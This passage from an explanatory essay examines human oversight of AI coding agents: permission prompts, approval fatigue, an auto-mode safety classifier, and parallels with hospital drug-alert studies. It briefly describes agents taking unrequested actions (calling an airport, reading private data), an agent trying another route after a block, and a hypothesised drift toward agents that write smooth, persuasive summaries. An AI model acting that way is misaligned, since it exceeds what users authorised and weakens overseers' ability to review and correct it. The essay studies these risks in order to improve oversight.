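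Several features of the experiment put the targeted prompts at a disadvantage. These prompts looked the same as the others and included no explanation of why the model had chosen them, so participants had no particular reason to be suspicious. Eighteen decisions are also too few to cause much fatigue, which removes one of the main advantages of asking less often. Some people may also have been glad of the unrequested help. In the group that saw every prompt, 30 of 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. A refusal rate below 100% is less worrying for actions like that than for a command that destroys files.

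The group that wrote its own rules blocked significantly fewer unrequested actions than the group asked to approve every action. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, but the result was similar without them. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and when the prompt came they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. For example, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for reading private data, although none of the day's tasks required it and "never" would not have interfered with their work.

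A record of past approvals does not reveal what people want either. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that decisions depended on the scope and risk of an action, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. Someone may approve the same command ten times because it was harmless each time, or because they had stopped reading. The researchers therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. They want prompts to show more clearly what an action will do and whether the user can undo it, which would also help with the unreadable commands in the incident reports.

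### Drug alerts sorted by severity

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for much longer. Their prescribing software warns doctors who order a drug that could interact badly with another the patient takes, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 drug interaction alerts at two academic medical centers that used the same service to detect interactions. Only one center displayed alerts differently according to severity.

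| Alerts that doctors heeded | Sorted by severity | Not sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure doesn't measure attention, because the sorted system blocked doctors from proceeding when they got the most severe alerts. The result for moderate alerts is more informative because doctors could dismiss those at both centers, though the two centers may have differed in other ways.

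Later evidence suggests that the form of alerts matters more than their number. Until 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used its own system, which treated drug interaction alerts differently according to severity. It then bought a commercial system. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) studied the change in the hospital's outpatient clinics. The old system blocked doctors from prescribing the most dangerous combinations, required a reason for overriding moderate alerts, and showed minor alerts only as text on the screen. In the new system, alerts of every level interrupted doctors in one batch at the end of the order, and a single click dismissed them all.

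Under the new system, interrupting alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. The share of moderate alerts that doctors heeded fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. For the most severe alerts, it fell to 8.4% from 100%, when compliance was enforced. The new system warned about many more drug combinations, some of them less important, but that explains only part of the drop, because doctors also dismissed more alerts about the same pairs of drugs. For one common pair, an antidepressant and a stomach medicine, the share of alerts they heeded fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

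In 2016, the hospital hid the minor alerts, which cut interruptions by half. Doctors then heeded 12.7% of the most severe alerts, up from 9.1%, and 9.2% of moderate ones, up from 6.9%. These gains were smaller than expected if the number of alerts had been the main problem. Wright and colleagues conclude that the timing of the alerts and what doctors had to do about them probably mattered more. They also consider whether doctors had stopped trusting the system, in which case removing the bad alerts may not be enough to restore that trust.

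A hospital in Baltimore had a similar experience when it switched off drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that, among orders that produced a single alert, the share of interaction alerts that doctors heeded rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. This small rise may only reflect the removal of alerts that deserved less attention. Doctors paid no more attention to warnings about duplicate drugs, and slightly less to warnings about allergies. The number of interaction alerts they heeded fell from 398 to 175 over periods of equal length, so the change seems to have removed some useful corrections along with many useless interruptions.

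Severe warnings don't always get attention either. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a Belgian hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions.

The most encouraging result comes from a randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, which limited alerts to drug interactions that were high-risk in intensive care. Patients there received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. This outcome reflects patient safety more directly than the share of alerts that doctors heed. However, only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so some of the benefit may have come from introducing serious alerts rather than removing minor ones.

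Doctors are sometimes right to override an alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 alerts that primary care doctors had overridden and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. Forcing doctors to obey every alert could therefore deny some patients a drug they need. Hard stops make sense for drug combinations that are almost never justified, but doctors need to be able to override the other alerts.

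A permission prompt in a coding agent is much like an alert in the Boston hospital's commercial system, because one click dismisses either. Auto mode's block works more like a hard stop, although the agent can try another route and the developer can usually overrule it by naming the exact action. Auto mode lacks the old Boston system's middle level, where a person had to give a reason before continuing. Judging by that system, requiring a reason for a few commands might get more attention than requiring a click. The comparison is loose, because a doctor can judge the risk from two drug names more easily than a developer can from a long command.

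### What overseers may lose

Removing prompts could also do harm that would not show up in a count of blocked commands. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about the situation when it fails, yet the failures left for them to handle are the rare and difficult ones.

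The argument applies to coding because developers who stop writing code may lose the skill to judge it, and even skilled developers lack the context to judge an agent's next step if they haven't followed its work. Auto mode can leave developers without that context. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, a developer who may not have looked at the session for an hour has to decide whether to allow the last one.

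Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight may reinforce itself. AI companies often train and evaluate their models on signals such as user approval. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favor agents that write confident summaries and easy-to-skim plans, which would make careful review even less likely. They present this as a risk, not an observed effect.

Most of the evidence for lost skill comes from other settings, such as people writing essays with a chatbot, and from developers' own accounts. The Polish colonoscopy results also suggest a loss of skill, with the same doubts about cause. For coding itself, Salerno and colleagues cite research by Balepur and colleagues in which students using coding agents got more done at first but understood the code less well.

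This doesn't mean developers should go back to approving every command. The students' understanding presumably suffered because the agent wrote the code, which happens with or without prompts. Clicking "allow" does little to build reviewing skill, and the testers who had seen the most prompts were the worst at noticing a dangerous one. Mitchell and colleagues argue against removing people from the work, and only indirectly against removing prompts. They count approval fatigue among the harms of current designs and want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgment.

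One objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only gives people something to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data that show some sign of adaptation, though. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than other users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They may have moved from approving single steps to watching the work as a whole, or they may interrupt more because the agent no longer stops for approval. The data don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

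Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will give overseers what they need, but they point out that people seldom read them closely and that a wrong explanation can mislead. Better tools also don't help an overseer who is tired at the end of a long shift.

The third objection is that AI systems will become reliable enough to make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on inattentive people's approvals could make it harder to achieve. In the 1,053 sessions, the automatic classifier performed far better than human review on single commands, which supports the objection. But the classifier only checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. It doesn't assess whether the project is going in a sensible direction, and developers' frequent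 objections to plans suggest that this is where they still contribute most.

The reviews Mitchell and colleagues propose would take more effort per decision than a prompt, but would happen less often. An agent could finish a unit of work and present all its changes together, so the developer could see how they fit. Before a consequential step, the tool could ask her what assumption her approval rests on, or have her record her own view before showing her the agent's. Employers could schedule regular work without AI to keep skills up, and plant errors to check whether reviewers still notice them. The swapped prompts in Anthropic's study show that such a test is practical, and a company could run the same one on its own staff.

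Most of these measures come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper doesn't test them on coding agents. Testing whether they preserve skill would take months. Developers could work with a prompt on every command, with auto mode alone, or with auto mode and a few demanding questions. They could then look for planted mistakes in unfamiliar code without an agent's help.
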